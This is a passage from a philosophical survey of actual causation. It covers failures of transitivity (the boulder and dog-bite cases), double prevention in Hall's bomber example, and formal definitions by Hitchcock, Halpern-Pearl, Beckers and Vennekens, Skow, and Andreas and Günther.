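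Many everyday processes have the same structure. Unwin (2010), in *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation*, describes a small fire that sets off a sprinkler system, which saves the rest of the house. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern describes a hot day that briefly raises someone's body temperature. The rise triggers the body's cooling mechanisms, which bring the temperature back to normal. We would not say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature.

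### The dog bite

McDermott's example, from 1995, looks similar but works differently. A right-handed terrorist has to push a button at noon to set off a bomb. Shortly before noon a dog bites his right hand, so he pushes the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. Let A be 1 if the dog attacks him. Let P be 0 if he does not push the button, 1 if he uses his right hand, and 2 if he uses his left. Let E be 1 if the bomb explodes:

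P = 1 + A

E = 1 if P ≠ 0, and E = 0 otherwise

If the dog had not bitten him, P would have been 1 instead of 2, so his pushing the button with his left hand depends on the bite. The explosion depends on P = 2, because setting P to 0 prevents it. By the dependence principle and transitivity, the bite caused the explosion, even though he would have pushed the button without it.

Hitchcock (2001) explains in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* how the two cases differ. The boulder affects the hiker's survival in two ways, by endangering him and by making him duck, and these effects cancel out. The bite could affect the explosion only through P. It can change which hand the terrorist uses, but to prevent the explosion, it would have to stop him from pushing the button at all.

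Defenders of transitivity can use this difference to explain the dog bite. L. A. Paul proposes that causes and effects are aspects of events. The bite caused the push to be left-handed, but the push's being left-handed did not cause the explosion, so no causal chain connects the bite to the explosion. Similarly, a contrastive theorist can say that the bite caused him to use his left hand rather than his right, whereas the explosion happened because he used his left hand rather than not pushing the button. Both replies are compatible with the dependence principle, provided we apply it to aspects or contrasts.

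However, Broadbent (2010) reports in *Causes of causes* that Hall changed the story so that the injured man orders an underling to push the button. It is hard to treat the order and the push it replaced as two versions of one event. The contrastive reply doesn't work for the boulder case either. The boulder caused the hiker to duck rather than stay upright, and he survived because he ducked rather than stayed upright, so the contrasts match. Anyone who wants to keep both transitivity and the dependence principle therefore needs a different reply to the boulder case.

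### Accepting that the boulder saved the hiker

Lewis accepted the conclusion. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, describes such cases as contests between two sides, Black and Red. Black makes a move that would have helped Black if Red had not responded, but Red finds an effective countermove and wins. Lewis's considered opinion is that Black's move caused Red's victory, though he admits to some ambivalence. He gives three explanations of why people resist this:

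- Red would often have won sooner without Black's move. The move therefore prevented one version of the victory as well as causing another, and people wrongly infer that a preventer cannot also be a cause.
- Moves like Black's generally help Black. People confuse this general tendency with what happened in the particular case.
- Red would have won anyway. But in cases of preemption we have already learned to accept causes that make no difference to whether the effect occurs.

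He also appeals to the practice of historians, who trace a chain of causes and conclude that the first event caused the last. Over long periods they have little alternative, because nobody knows what would have happened if a remote event had gone differently.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* describes Wright's NESS definition as both transitive and consistent with the dependence principle. If so, the definition also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival, by the same three steps.

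Lewis's third explanation is the most important because it removes the simplest objection to his view. But as Broadbent points out, we accept that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter because it seems obvious that it did. The intuition that the boulder did not save the hiker is equally strong. This intuition is also hard to dismiss as a judgment about what is worth mentioning, as Kroedel does with the bump in the street that led to Berta's death. The dog bite was recent, unusual and probably news to the listener, yet people still deny that it caused the explosion.

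Hitchcock adds a good argument that people don't recognise causes by tracing chains of dependence. On Lewis's original theory, we can recognise some preempting causes only through an obscure chain. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee does not. To connect the shot to the death, we have to imagine the trainee's bullet vanishing in mid-air after the supervisor has already held back. The chain in the boulder case is easier to trace, because the hiker's ducking is part of the story and we can easily imagine the hiker failing to duck. If we recognised causes by tracing such chains, the boulder should seem a more obvious cause than the trainee's shot, but the shot seems more obvious.

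The argument from historians is weaker than it looks. The inference may be safe for most causal chains in history, in which case historians would usually be right even if transitivity had exceptions.

### Hitchcock's active routes

Most later authors give up transitivity. Lewis used chains to deal with preemption, so they need another way to count the trainee's shot as a cause. Yablo, in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, argues that we expected causation to be transitive only because Lewis defined it by chains. If we instead deal with preemption by holding the right facts fixed, we no longer have a reason to expect transitivity.

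Hitchcock does so with the path-by-path test from the case of the leader and the two arsonists. He calls each path of arrows a route. A route from X to Z is active if Z depends on X when every variable between them but not on that route is held at its actual value. One event is a cause of another if an active route connects their variables in an appropriate model.

In the assassin case, one route runs directly from the trainee's shot to the death, and another runs through the supervisor. To test the direct route, we hold fixed that the supervisor did not shoot. If the trainee had not shot either, the victim would have lived, so the direct route is active and the trainee's shot is a cause of the death.

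The boulder case also has two routes, but neither is active:

- To test the direct route from B to S, we hold D at 1. The hiker ducks whether or not the boulder falls, so he survives either way.
- To test the route through D, we would hold fixed any variable that lies between B and S on another route. There is none, because the other route is direct. Setting B to 0 leaves S at 1, so S does not depend on B.

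The dog bite case has only one route, from A through P to E, and again there is nothing to hold fixed. The explosion does not depend on the bite, so the route is inactive.

Each link in the two chains still counts as causation. Only one route leads from the boulder to the ducking, and only one from the ducking to the survival. When there is only one route, it is active exactly when the effect depends on the cause, so the first two steps of the argument hold and only the third fails. With several routes, the definition can violate the dependence principle, as it does with the leader's order. Hitchcock's weaker version lets variables off the route take other values if these would not change what actually happened along it. It also lets us hold nothing fixed, so any event on which the effect depends is a cause. The boulder and the dog bite still do not count as causes under this version.

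A more detailed model makes trouble for Hitchcock, however. Let N be 1 if the boulder reaches a point one metre from the hiker's head, by which time it is too late to duck:

D = B

N = B

S = ¬N ∨ D

We now hold N at its actual value of 1 and set B to 0. The hiker sees no boulder and does not duck, but a boulder is a metre from his head, and it kills him. The route through D is therefore active, which makes the boulder's fall a cause of his survival. All three Halpern-Pearl definitions give the same result in this model, with N as the witness.

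Hitchcock replies that the model is inappropriate because using it means taking seriously the possibility that a boulder is in front of the hiker's face without having fallen. He thinks this possibility would not be far-fetched if there were a hidden boulder launcher on the hillside, and that we might well then say the first boulder saved the hiker by making him duck in time. The launcher would have to go off because the first boulder fell. This is a plausible account of how our judgements change, but it makes causation depend partly on which possibilities we are willing to consider.

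With or without the extra variable N in the model, the hiker would have survived if the boulder had not fallen, so the dependence principle never implies that the boulder caused his survival. That mistaken conclusion comes from holding N fixed, which Hitchcock's definition requires and the Halpern-Pearl definitions permit.

### When causation is transitive

Someone who gives up transitivity should explain why it seems so plausible. We readily say that a billiard player's shot caused the last ball to drop into the pocket, even if the shot first set several other balls in motion.

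Halpern explains this for chains of but-for causes. Suppose X1 = x1 is a but-for cause of X2 = x2, which is a but-for cause of X3 = x3. Then X1 = x1 is a but-for cause of X3 = x3 if two conditions hold:

- For every possible value of X2, some value of X1 would bring it about.
- X2 lies on every path of arrows from X1 to X3.

Since X3 = x3 depends on X2 = x2, some other value of X2 would prevent X3 = x3. The first condition lets us bring about that value by changing X1. The second ensures that X1 can affect X3 only through X2, so the change to X1 also prevents X3 = x3. The dog bite violates the first condition because the man pushes the button whether or not the dog bites. The boulder violates the second because an arrow runs directly from its fall to the hiker's survival.

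Beckers and Vennekens look for a condition that also covers chains in which some of the links are not dependences. They use a weaker relation than causation, which they call contributing. An event contributes directly to another if it belongs to a directly sufficient set of actual events that would not be sufficient without it. An event contributes to another if a chain of direct contributions connects them, so contributing is always transitive. Their condition for causation is this:

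If C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E, provided that C's absence would not have contributed to E.

When Suzy alone throws a rock at a window, her throw causes the rock to hit, which causes the window to shatter. If she had not thrown, her not throwing would not have contributed to the window's shattering, so her throw counts as a cause under the condition. But if the boulder had not fallen, its absence would have guaranteed the hiker's survival, so the boulder does not count as a cause under the condition. If the dog had not bitten the terrorist, he would have pushed the button with his right hand, so the absence of a bite would have contributed to the explosion.

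The condition also limits how much transitivity we should give up. Suppose an assassin puts cyanide in someone's coffee, and an accomplice adds a liquid that reacts with the cyanide to form arsenic. Either poison is enough to kill the victim, who drinks both. The liquid caused the arsenic to form, and the arsenic was a cause of death. If the accomplice had not added the liquid, its absence would not have contributed to the death, so by the condition the liquid was a cause too. Under the updated Halpern-Pearl definition, the liquid was not a cause, but it would have been one if it had formed arsenic by reacting with the coffee instead of the cyanide. That difference does not seem relevant to whether the liquid was a cause of death.

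Beckers and Vennekens connect the condition to a principle that Carolina Sartorio proposed in 2005, which they call asymmetry. Under this principle, if an event caused an effect, its absence would not also have caused that effect. They prove that asymmetry, transitivity and the dependence principle are inconsistent, and the dog bite illustrates the proof. The dependence principle and transitivity together imply that the bite caused the explosion. If there had been no bite, the same reasoning would imply that its absence caused the explosion. Beckers and Vennekens keep the dependence principle and asymmetry, and restrict transitivity just enough to make all three consistent.

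They then define C as a cause of E if C contributes to E and the absence of C would not have contributed to it. This definition satisfies the dependence principle. If E depends on C, then E would not have occurred without C, so the absence of C could not have contributed to E. They also prove that C must then have contributed to E.

Their definition has a problem with preemption. If the trainee assassin had not shot, the supervisor would have, and the victim would still have died. The absence of the trainee's shot would therefore have contributed to the death, so by their definition the shot was not a cause. Beckers and Vennekens reply that a realistic model should allow for the supervisor missing or losing nerve, in which case the shot does count as a cause. If the supervisor could not fail, they accept that it was not one. That is hard to believe, since the trainee's bullet killed the victim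 whether or not the supervisor could have failed. They also acknowledge that the definition needs information about timing to deal with cases like Suzy and Billy's. But someone can accept their condition for transitivity, and the dependence principle, without accepting this definition.

### Giving up the dependence principle

Hall at first kept transitivity instead, and gave up the claim that dependence has any deep connection with the central kind of causation. Unwin quotes him as calling this "a price well worth paying". Hall later abandoned this view. In *Two Concepts of Causation* he keeps both principles by assigning them to different kinds of causation, dependence and production, the second of which he takes to be transitive.

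The best reason to keep transitivity is that causal links seem to combine. Broadbent contrasts causation with touching. If one object touches a second and the second touches a third, this does not make the first touch the third. But when Suzy's throw causes her rock to hit the bottle, and the hit causes the bottle to shatter, the throw seems to cause the shattering because of these two links. Unwin similarly argues that scientists explain how one event caused another by describing the mechanism between them step by step. If transitivity could fail, they would also have to show that the steps combine, and it is unclear what further fact could show this.

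Halpern's conditions supply such a fact for chains of dependence. A scientist who knows that the intermediate event can vary as required, and that there is no other path from cause to effect, can infer that the first event made a difference to the last. Experimenters do check for these substantive facts about the mechanism. Broadbent objects that theories like Hitchcock's may classify cases correctly without explaining why causal links combine. The objection is fair against a bare definition but weaker against Halpern's proof, which derives the overall dependence from the links.

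Broadbent denies both that causation is transitive and that dependence is sufficient for it. He proposes that an event is a cause only if it would have been absent had the effect been absent. If the hiker had not survived, the boulder would still have fallen, so on this proposal its fall did not cause his survival. But evaluating this conditional requires reasoning backwards from effect to cause, which the standard reading of counterfactuals forbids. His condition can also exclude events on which an effect plainly depends. A fire depends on oxygen, for example, but if a match had failed to start one, we would not infer that there was no oxygen.

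Transitivity would still face problems if we gave up the dependence principle. Unwin describes a rod whose height one lever controls and whose horizontal position another controls. A third lever, connected to the rod, moves only when the rod's height changes. Moving the horizontal lever helps to cause the rod to be exactly where it is, and the rod's being there causes the third lever to be where it is. By transitivity, the horizontal lever is a cause of the third lever's position, even though moving it has no effect on the third lever. Each link is an ordinary mechanical connection, so someone who thinks that causation is production faces the problem too. As with the dog bite, we could avoid the problem by treating the rod's height and horizontal position as separate causes, but someone who accepts the dependence principle can give the same reply.

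The boulder case is therefore weak evidence against the principle. The argument uses the principle only to show that the boulder made the hiker duck and that ducking saved his life, and most people would accept both claims without having heard of the principle. Anyone who blames the principle has to deny one of these claims. The first is hard to deny on any theory, since light from the boulder reached the hiker's eyes and he reacted to it. An opponent who instead denies that ducking saved him needs a reason other than wanting to preserve transitivity.

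## The bomber and its escort: double prevention and theories of production

When the hiker ducked, he prevented the boulder from hitting him, and the hit would have prevented his survival. Philosophers call it double prevention when one event prevents a second that would have prevented a third. We naturally say that ducking caused the hiker to survive. In other cases of double prevention, the first event is so remote from the third that many philosophers deny it was a cause.

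Hall gives an example from an imagined third world war. Suzy is flying a bomber towards an enemy target, with Billy as her only escort. Billy spots a fighter flown by a pilot called Enemy and shoots it down. Suzy bombs the target as planned. If Billy had not fired, Enemy would have shot Suzy down, and she would not have bombed the target.

Let P be 1 if Enemy is on patrol, B be 1 if Billy fires, A be 1 if Enemy attacks Suzy, S be 1 if Suzy flies her mission, and E be 1 if the target explodes. The context sets P, B and S to 1, and the other equations are:

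A = P ∧ ¬B

E = S ∧ ¬A

| Intervention | P | B | S | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P ← 0 and B ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting B to 0 prevents the explosion, so by the dependence principle Billy's shot caused it. But the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who knows nothing about it, and no physical process leads from the shot to her plane or to the target. When Hall asked people informally whether the shot was a cause, their answers varied a lot. He therefore turns from intuitions about the case to general claims about causation.

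### Five theses that conflict

Hall considers five theses, all of which he finds plausible:

- Transitivity: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third.
- Locality: a sequence of intermediate causes, without gaps in space or time, connects every cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: the laws of nature and the non-causal character of a process determine its causal structure. An exact copy of the process under the same laws therefore has the same causal structure, whatever surrounds it.
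- Dependence: counterfactual dependence between distinct events is sufficient for causation.
- Omissions: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause or an effect.

Double prevention brings Dependence into conflict with each of the first three theses. The conflict with Transitivity has the same form as in the boulder case. Enemy's alarm clock woke him in time to go on patrol, which led Billy to shoot him down, so Dependence and Transitivity together imply that the alarm clock helped to destroy the target. The Omissions thesis conflicts with all three in similar ways.

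If Billy's shot is a cause of the explosion, locality fails, because no continuous sequence of causes leads from one to the other. Causation across a gap would also be common, since nearly all laws allow double prevention. Even under the classical laws for colliding balls, one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third. Physicists, however, treat action at a distance as a remarkable feature that a law might have.

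One could try to fill the gap with absences: Enemy does not approach Suzy, does not aim, and does not fire. Hall replies that even if absences have locations, these are located where Enemy would have met Suzy. She might have swerved to avoid him, so that place may not be on the path she actually flew, and the chain of absences need not reach her plane.

Hall adds some detail to show the conflict with Intrinsicness. When Billy shot Enemy down, Enemy had no plans to attack Suzy. He was waiting for radio instructions, and his base would have told him to attack the nearest suitable target, which was Suzy. In a second version, Billy's shot and Suzy's flight were exactly the same, but the base intended to call Enemy home. Enemy was then no threat to Suzy, so Billy's shot did not cause the explosion. If the shot did cause it in the first version, then two identical processes differ in their causal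 structure. Counting the base's intentions among the causes of the explosion would restore Intrinsicness, but Hall finds that ridiculous.

A defender of Dependence can reply that we should expect this, because whether Billy protected Suzy depends on what Enemy was going to do, and that is not part of Suzy's flight. Hall thinks counterfactual theorists cannot easily give up the first three theses, because they need them to deal with preemption. For example, Lewis's chains rely on Transitivity. Intrinsicness could explain why Suzy's rock broke the bottle, since its flight was much the same as it would have been if Billy had not thrown. However, the Halpern-Pearl definitions deal with preemption by holding other variables fixed and use none of the three theses, so their supporters can keep Dependence and reject all three.

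### Dependence and production as two concepts

Hall concludes that all five theses are true, but of two different kinds of causation. Dependence and Omissions are true of counterfactual dependence between distinct events. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of what he calls production, in which one event helps to bring about another.

Most causes are causes in both senses, which Hall thinks is why people overlook the difference. But when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at the bottle, Suzy's throw produces the shattering even though the shattering does not depend on it. Billy's shot at Enemy is the reverse case, as is the April rain that delayed a forest fire until June. The June fire depends on the rain but was not produced by it.

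Dependence and production also seem to have different uses. Suppose you care only about whether your team wins, and it is certain to win if you sit out but will probably lose if you play. You should sit out, even though you can help to produce a victory only by playing, because what matters to your decision is how the result depends on what you do. By contrast, an electron's state at one time must help to produce its state at a later time if it is to be the same electron throughout. Hall argues that if the earlier state had merely prevented something that would have prevented the later one, they could not be states of a single electron.

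Explanations use both production and dependence. Suppose Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips and her rock breaks the window. We would cite Suzy's throw to explain what led up to the breakage, and Billy's trip to explain why the window broke even though he ran to stop her.

### Hall's definition of production

Hall defines production for deterministic laws, and assumes that causes never act backwards in time or across a gap in time. His definition has four steps:

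1. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event e if the laws guarantee e on the supposition that those events occur and no others occur at that time. It is minimally sufficient if no smaller set within it is sufficient.
2. The event e has a pure causal history back to a time t if there is exactly one minimally sufficient set for e at every moment between t and e, and these sets fit together. They fit together if tracing the members of a later set back to an earlier time, by the same method, gives exactly the earlier set.
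3. An event c is a proximate cause of e if both belong to a structure of events that matches some pure causal history, which may come from another possible situation with the same laws.
4. An event c produces e if a chain of proximate causes leads from c to e.

The first step supposes that no other events occur, which is nearly always false. This supposition is meant to remove whatever surrounds the process. Absences do not count as events here, so they cannot produce anything.

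The third step deals with preemption. When both children throw rocks, there are two minimally sufficient sets for the shattering, one containing Suzy's throw and the other Billy's, so the shattering has no pure causal history back to the throws. But Suzy's throw and her rock's flight match the history the shattering would have had if Billy had not thrown. Billy's throw has no such match, because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's match is imperfect, since the gravity of Billy's rock slightly alters the path of hers, and Hall leaves open how close a match must be.

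If Suzy's flight were the only thing happening at the moment Billy fires at Enemy, apart from standing conditions such as the presence of the target, there would be no Enemy to attack her and the target would explode. Suzy's flight is therefore minimally sufficient for the explosion, and the minimally sufficient set does not include Billy's shot. Looking for a match in another history does not help, because the shot is unnecessary in any history that contains a copy of Suzy's flight.

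Billy's shot thus does not produce the explosion, although the explosion depends on it. A theory that equated causation with production would violate the dependence principle. Hall intends this result, and he requires the sets to fit together partly to secure it. Suppose one neuron's firing starts a process that leads to e, but also sends a signal that would stop the process, and a second neuron's firing blocks the signal. The first firing is not sufficient for e without the second, so the minimally sufficient set contains both. But once the second neuron has blocked the signal, the rest of the process traces back only to the first. The sets do not fit together, so the second neuron does not count as a producer.

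### Pulling a trigger

*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) presents Jonathan Schaffer's argument that production is not the only kind of causation, using Schaffer's example of a gun. When the gun is cocked, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, and the spring uncoils and drives the striker into the cartridge, which makes the gunpowder explode. Pulling the trigger thus prevents the sear from preventing the spring from uncoiling.

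This is double prevention, but pulling a trigger plainly causes a gun to fire. Let K be 1 if the sear is in position, T be 1 if someone pulls the trigger, H be 1 if the sear holds the spring back, C be 1 if the spring is compressed, and F be 1 if the gun fires:

H = K ∧ ¬T

F = C ∧ ¬H

These equations are the same as the bomber's except for the letters, and the trigger corresponds to Billy's shot. A definition that uses only the equations and the variables' values must therefore treat the trigger and Billy's shot alike.

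Schaffer's other examples are just as ordinary. A bullet through the heart kills by stopping the heart from preventing oxygen starvation in the brain. Calcium makes a muscle contract by stopping the protein tropomyosin from preventing the contraction. James Woodward adds the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, in which lactose disables a protein that would otherwise switch off the genes for digesting lactose. Woodward says genetics textbooks treat this as causation.

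Hall can say that pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire in the sense of dependence. But he also thinks production is the more central kind of causation, partly because people are less sure about cases of dependence without production. The trigger is such a case, yet hardly anyone doubts that pulling it causes the gun to fire.

Someone who recognises only production has a harder time. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that double prevention is never causation, and that causing a harm is morally worse than allowing it. As Skow reports, Moore admits that shooting someone in the heart seems as bad as stabbing them there. He therefore calls some double preventers "near-causes", morally similar to causes, but he cannot define the term.

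### Blocking and interrupting

Skow thinks that the trigger and bomber cases differ in a way that their equations don't capture. The sear may have been holding back the spring for an hour before someone pulls the trigger, whereas Enemy was going to stop Suzy but never did. Skow calls the first case interrupting double prevention, because pulling the trigger ends an act of prevention already under way. He calls the second blocking double prevention, because Billy stops Enemy before any prevention has begun. In his view, interrupting is causation and blocking is not.

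This sorts many examples the way people tend to. If two pillars lean against each other and you push one away, you cause the other to fall. The April rain did not cause the June fire, because the May lightning had not yet begun to burn the forest when the rain fell. Skow also discusses the real case of Judge Tally, who learned that some men were on their way to kill a man named Ross. Someone had sent a telegram to warn Ross, but Tally told the operator in Ross's town not to deliver it, and the men killed Ross. Tally interrupted the delivery, but nothing had yet begun to hold back the killers, so this is a case of blocking.

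Skow therefore rejects the dependence principle. Ross's death and the destruction of the target both depend on acts that he does not count as causes.

Skow's second argument is that Hall's conflicts arise only from blocking. Whatever holds back a process must presumably be connected to it, as the sear is to the spring. The event that removes the restraint will then be connected to the process too, which satisfies Locality. He admits that this is not a proof. As for Transitivity, the boulder case requires a threat that never takes effect, but an interrupted preventer has already had some effect. Suppose Billy runs to catch a falling branch before it breaks a bottle. On the way he kicks a basketball, which bounces off a tree. He catches the branch, but the ball then hits him and he drops the branch. Billy's running caused the ball to hit him, which caused the branch to fall and break the bottle.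 Here his running does seem to be a cause of the breakage.

Woodward offers a different explanation of why people accept only some double preventers as causes. He thinks we call a double preventer a cause when the dependence is stable, meaning that it would persist under a wide range of changes in the circumstances. Skow answers with a variant of the two pillars in which Suzy pushes one away. Had the room been very slightly warmer or cooler, someone else would have pushed it away if she had not. The dependence on her push is therefore unstable, yet her push still clearly causes the other pillar to fall.

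Skow's distinction faces a problem with timing. Suppose a climber falls and someone cuts her rope. Cutting it just before it goes taut is blocking, because the rope has not begun to hold her, but cutting it just after is interrupting. Skow must say that the later cut caused her death and the earlier one did not. That is hard to believe, since she would have lived without the cut in either case. The case also suggests that people may see his examples so differently because of distance, not because of whether the prevention has begun. The rope is tied to the climber and the sear touches the spring, whereas Billy is hundreds of miles from Suzy.

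### Objections to having two concepts

An obvious objection to Hall is that one concept of causation would be simpler than two. Hall agrees that we should look for a single concept first, but compares this to searching for lost keys in the tidy part of a room. It makes sense to start there because the search is easy, but that is no reason to think the keys are there.

One might also say that Hall has found two kinds of causation under one concept. A child's genetic mother, birth mother and the woman who raised the child can be three different people, but it is unclear whether "mother" therefore expresses three concepts. Hall does not mind which description we choose, provided we accept that the two relations need different analyses. He also concedes that he has no positive argument for dividing the five theses into just these two groups, and our talk of causes might be messier than this division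 suggests.

A more serious problem is that whether one event produces another can depend on how closely we look. Suppose a device fires only if it receives signals from both C and D. C and D both seem to help produce the firing. But inside the device, the signal from C may both drive the output and set off a second signal that would block it, while D only prevents the block. D is then a double preventer. Hall accepts that D is a producer under the first description and not under the second. Many apparent cases of production could turn out to involve double prevention, as firing the gun does when we look at the mechanism behind the trigger.

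Other cases fit neither concept. Suppose Suzy has a second escort, who would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. The explosion no longer depends on Billy's shot, and his shot still does not produce it. Yet Hall is inclined to give Billy some credit, since the second escort did nothing. If Suzy instead has a shield that makes her plane invulnerable, he finds it hard to give Billy any credit. He suggests that when we judge the first case, we hold fixed that the second escort did not fire, and the explosion then depends on Billy's shot. The Halpern-Pearl definitions deal with preemption in the same way. Holding this fact fixed makes the dependence half of Hall's theory more complicated than simple counterfactual dependence.

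### Production through absences

In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (2018), Beckers and Vennekens look for a compromise between dependence and production. They note that Hall adopted two concepts of causation because he could not find such a compromise, and that he later abandoned this view. In their theory, dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, and production is necessary but not sufficient.

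Their account of production adds time to the relation of contributing. One event contributes to another if a chain of directly sufficient sets leads from the first to the second. Each event and absence has a time, and an absence's time is the moment at which earlier events first guaranteed it. One event produces another if it contributes to the other through a chain in which the conditions for each step are in place no later than that step's result. When both children throw rocks, Billy's throw does not produce the shattering, because his rock arrives after the bottle has broken.

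Beckers and Vennekens then take the definition from their work on transitivity and replace contributing with production. Under the resulting definition, C is a cause of E if C produces E and the absence of C would not have produced E.

Billy's shot at Enemy meets both conditions. B = 1 guarantees A = 0. A = 0 and S = 1 together guarantee the explosion, but S = 1 alone does not. The shot therefore produces the explosion through the absence of an attack. Without the shot, there would have been no explosion, so nothing would have produced it.

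Hall holds that only events can belong to a chain of production, so a chain cannot pass through the absence of an attack. Allowing absences in the chain also removes his problem with the device. On Beckers and Vennekens' account, D produces the firing whether or not we look inside the device.

Their definition satisfies the dependence principle. They prove this for variables with two values. Suppose E depends on C. From the actual events and absences in place by the time of E, choose a set that directly guarantees E and contains nothing superfluous. Without C, E would not have occurred, so at least one member of this set, call it D, would have been missing. D directly produces E. If D is C, then C produces E. If not, D also depends on C, and we can repeat the argument with D in place of E. The model has finitely many variables and no loops, so we must eventually reach C. The second condition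 holds because E would not have occurred without C.

The proof also shows that this kind of production is much weaker than Hall's. It holds wherever there is dependence, so it doesn't require a physical connection between cause and effect. Anyone who doubted that Billy's shot was a cause because nothing linked it to Suzy will have the same reason to doubt that it was a producer.

Beckers and Vennekens find some support for combining dependence and production in experiments published by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues in 2015. The results, from a set of physical test cases, suggested that people's causal judgements reflect both whether a cause made a difference to the effect's occurring and how it made the effect occur. But as Beckers and Vennekens acknowledge, the experiments used a different notion of production from theirs, so the results do not show that people accept production through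 absences.

### Counterfactual NESS

The second condition still excludes some genuine causes, such as the trainee assassin's shot when the supervisor could not have failed. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* corrects this by comparing the path from the cause to the effect with the path that would have led from the cause's absence to the same effect.

In that paper, Beckers formalises Wright's NESS relation as a chain of direct contributions, without using times. He then defines X = x as a cause of Y = y if X = x is a NESS cause of Y = y along some path, and some other value x′ would not have been a NESS cause of Y = y along that path or any part of it. A direct path counts as part of any other path. The trainee's shot is a cause of the death because it leads there directly, whereas its absence would have led there only through the supervisor. The boulder's fall is not a cause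 of the hiker's survival, because it leads there through the ducking, and its absence would have led there directly.

This definition also satisfies the dependence principle. If Y = y depends on X = x, then X = x is a NESS cause of Y = y along some path, by the same argument as for Beckers and Vennekens's definition but with the times left out. If X is set to the value that prevents Y = y, then Y = y does not occur, so nothing is a NESS cause of it along any path. In the bomber case, the path from Billy's shot to the explosion goes through A.

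According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, two earlier attempts to formalise NESS, one by Alexander Bochman and one by Halpern, violate the dependence principle. Halpern's definition fails when the trainee does not shoot and the supervisor does. The victim would have lived without the supervisor's shot, but the definition does not count that shot as a cause. This violation counts against the definition, since the supervisor's bullet killed the victim.

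The second escort and the shield separate the definitions that do satisfy the principle. For the second escort, let C be 1 if that pilot fires, with C = P ∧ ¬B and A = P ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C. For the shield, let H be 1 if it is up, as it was before Billy fired, and let D be 1 if Enemy brings Suzy down, with D = A ∧ ¬H and E = S ∧ ¬D. The definitions then give these answers to the question of whether Billy's shot caused the explosion:

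| Definition | No backup | Second escort | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Yes | Yes | Only part of a cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2018) | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The principle settles only the first column. Hall is inclined to answer yes for the second escort and no for the shield, and none of the three definitions fully agrees with him. Under Beckers and Vennekens's definition, the second escort makes Billy's shot irrelevant for the same reason the supervisor does in the assassin case, and they could again reply that a realistic backup might fail. Under counterfactual NESS, the shot counts as a cause despite the shield because the absence of an attack was enough on its own to keep Suzy in the air.

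Comparing paths also has a drawback, because the verdict can depend on how we represent the same situation. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that determines which of two tracks a train takes, and the tracks later rejoin. If a single variable represents the track, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival under counterfactual NESS, because leaving the switch alone would have led to the arrival along the same path in the model. If each track has its own variable, the paths differ and flipping the switch is a cause.

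### Removing information about the effect

Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, also analyse causation as a kind of production, but they do not start by supposing that the cause was absent. They begin with a complete list of what happened and delete items until the equations no longer settle whether the effect occurred. They then add the candidate cause. It counts as a cause if three conditions hold:

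1. The candidate cause and the effect both occurred.
2. For some way of deleting information that leaves the effect open, adding the candidate cause guarantees the effect, and it still does so if we also set any other variables to their actual values.
3. There is no way of deleting information, including the information that the candidate cause occurred, that leaves the effect open and lets the absence of the candidate cause guarantee it.

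In the bomber case, we can keep only the facts that Enemy is on patrol and Suzy is flying. These facts leave open whether the explosion happens, because Billy might or might not fire. Adding the fact that he fires rules out an attack by Enemy and guarantees the explosion. Andreas and Günther therefore count Billy's shot, the double preventer, as a cause.

Taken literally, however, Andreas and Günther's third condition excludes Billy's shot. If we keep only the facts that Enemy is on patrol and that there was no attack, the explosion is open, because Suzy might not be flying. If we then add that Billy does not fire, the equations imply an attack, which contradicts the fact we kept. Under their definitions, contradictory information guarantees everything, so the absence of the shot guarantees the explosion, and the shot is not a cause. This looks like an oversight, and we can repair it by requiring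 the information we keep to be consistent with the absence of the candidate cause. Billy's shot then satisfies the condition, as they intended.

Andreas and Günther attribute the dependence principle to counterfactual theories in Lewis's tradition and do not adopt it for their own analysis. Their analysis violates the principle even with the repair. In the simple model of the boulder, the hiker survives whether or not the boulder falls, because he ducks if it does. The equations alone guarantee his survival, so deleting information never leaves it undetermined, and nothing counts as a cause of it, not even his ducking, without which he would have died. Ducking also fails to count as a cause in their more detailed model.

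The two-key lock gives the same kind of result. The deputy always copies the manager, and the lock opens only if both turn their keys. If we keep the fact that either one turned a key, the equations imply that the other did too and that the lock opened. If we keep neither fact, adding the deputy's action does not guarantee that the lock opens, because the manager may have done nothing. The deputy's action therefore isn't a cause, although the lock would have stayed closed without it. These violations count against the analysis, since the hiker's ducking and the deputy's key both obviously contributed. A preference for production over dependence does not explain the violations, because the deputy's key physically turned in the lock.

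*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) counts seven definitions by Andreas and Günther in seven papers and proves that the latest is equivalent to an earlier one. In *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, Ackermans (2025) shows that a theory Andreas and Günther presented as an alternative to counterfactual thinking is equivalent to a partly counterfactual one. Beckers blames a problem with their 2021 definition on their non-standard causal models.

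Andreas and Günther argue that their later "epochetic" analysis (from a Greek word for suspending judgement) fits our causal judgements better than counterfactual accounts do. Their main objection in 2022 was that counterfactual theorists handle preemption by holding facts fixed, which also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. This is a fair objection to several definitions, but not to the dependence principle, which does not make the boulder a cause.

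## The unwatered plant: omissions and definitions that consult what is normal

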